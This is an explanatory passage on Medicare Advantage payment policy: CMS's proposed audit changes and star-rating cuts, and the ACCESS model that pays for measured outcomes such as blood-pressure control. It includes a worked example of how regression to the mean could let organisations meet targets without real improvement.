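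On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits that it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, according to *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The proposal is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The wider rule would also make it easier for CMS to exclude healthcare providers suspected of fraud, according to *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026).

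Recovering $9 billion would mean collecting more than 650 times the $13.7 million that CMS collected in its audits of 2007 data. CMS could not do this without extrapolation or far larger samples. If it sampled 201 people in each of about 700 contracts, it would have to recover about $64,000 per person sampled, several times what it pays for an average member. Spread over all 34.9 million members, however, $9 billion is only about $260 each. The estimate therefore depends on rules that insurers are likely to challenge in court again.

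Even with perfect audits, insurers could still profit from correct codes without treating anybody. Stricter audits would also give them more reason to seek fuller notes, which AI scribes can produce very cheaply.

### Paying for better health

Medicare could avoid some of these problems by paying for results. It already does so to a limited extent through quality bonuses, although MedPAC considers the ratings behind them inadequate. On 20 November 2026, CMS proposed reforms to the ratings that would cut payments to insurers by more than $100 billion over ten years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). That averages over $10 billion a year, compared with bonuses of about $16 billion in 2026. Medicare would spend less on bonuses tied to a poor measure of quality, but the cut alone would not reduce what an insurer earns from a diagnosis code.

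CMS is testing a more direct approach in traditional Medicare. Its ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is a voluntary ten-year programme that began in July 2026. It makes regular payments to organisations that use technology to help manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The organisations earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach measured goals, such as lower blood pressure.

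An organisation in ACCESS can earn the full payment only if Mr Smith's high blood pressure comes down or stays under control. Recording the diagnosis is not enough. This requirement is much closer to what he wants from his doctor than a diagnosis code is. It also rewards improvement, whereas the Medicare Advantage formula would eventually reduce the payment if he got better.

But blood pressure is still a proxy for health, and high readings tend to fall by themselves, as high yearly costs do. Suppose the average reading in a population is 140, and 60 per cent of the variation between readings reflects lasting differences between people. A patient whose first reading is 160 will have a next reading of about 152 without treatment, so chance alone would provide 8 points of a 10-point goal.

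An organisation could therefore do well by enrolling people just after a high blood pressure reading, repeating the measurement until it got a low result, or avoiding patients who seemed unlikely to improve. Some older patients become dizzy and fall if doctors lower their blood pressure too far, and a programme that rewarded only the reading would not count that harm.

CMS could reduce the effect of chance by averaging several readings from before treatment and several from after, preferably taken by someone the organisation does not pay. It could also compare patients in the programme with similar patients outside it, since both groups' readings would drift back towards the average. But if CMS relied on diagnosis codes to find similar patients, fuller coding could distort the comparison. Assigning patients at random would avoid this, but organisations and patients choose whether to join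 ACCESS.

It is too early to know whether ACCESS improves health. Even if it does, extending it to everything that insurers pay for would be difficult. A year's progress is fairly easy to measure in someone with high blood pressure or pain, but much harder in someone with dementia or terminal cancer, whose health will get worse even with excellent care. An insurer paid only for improvement would have good reason to avoid such people, so insurers would still need a payment that reflected these people's expected costs.
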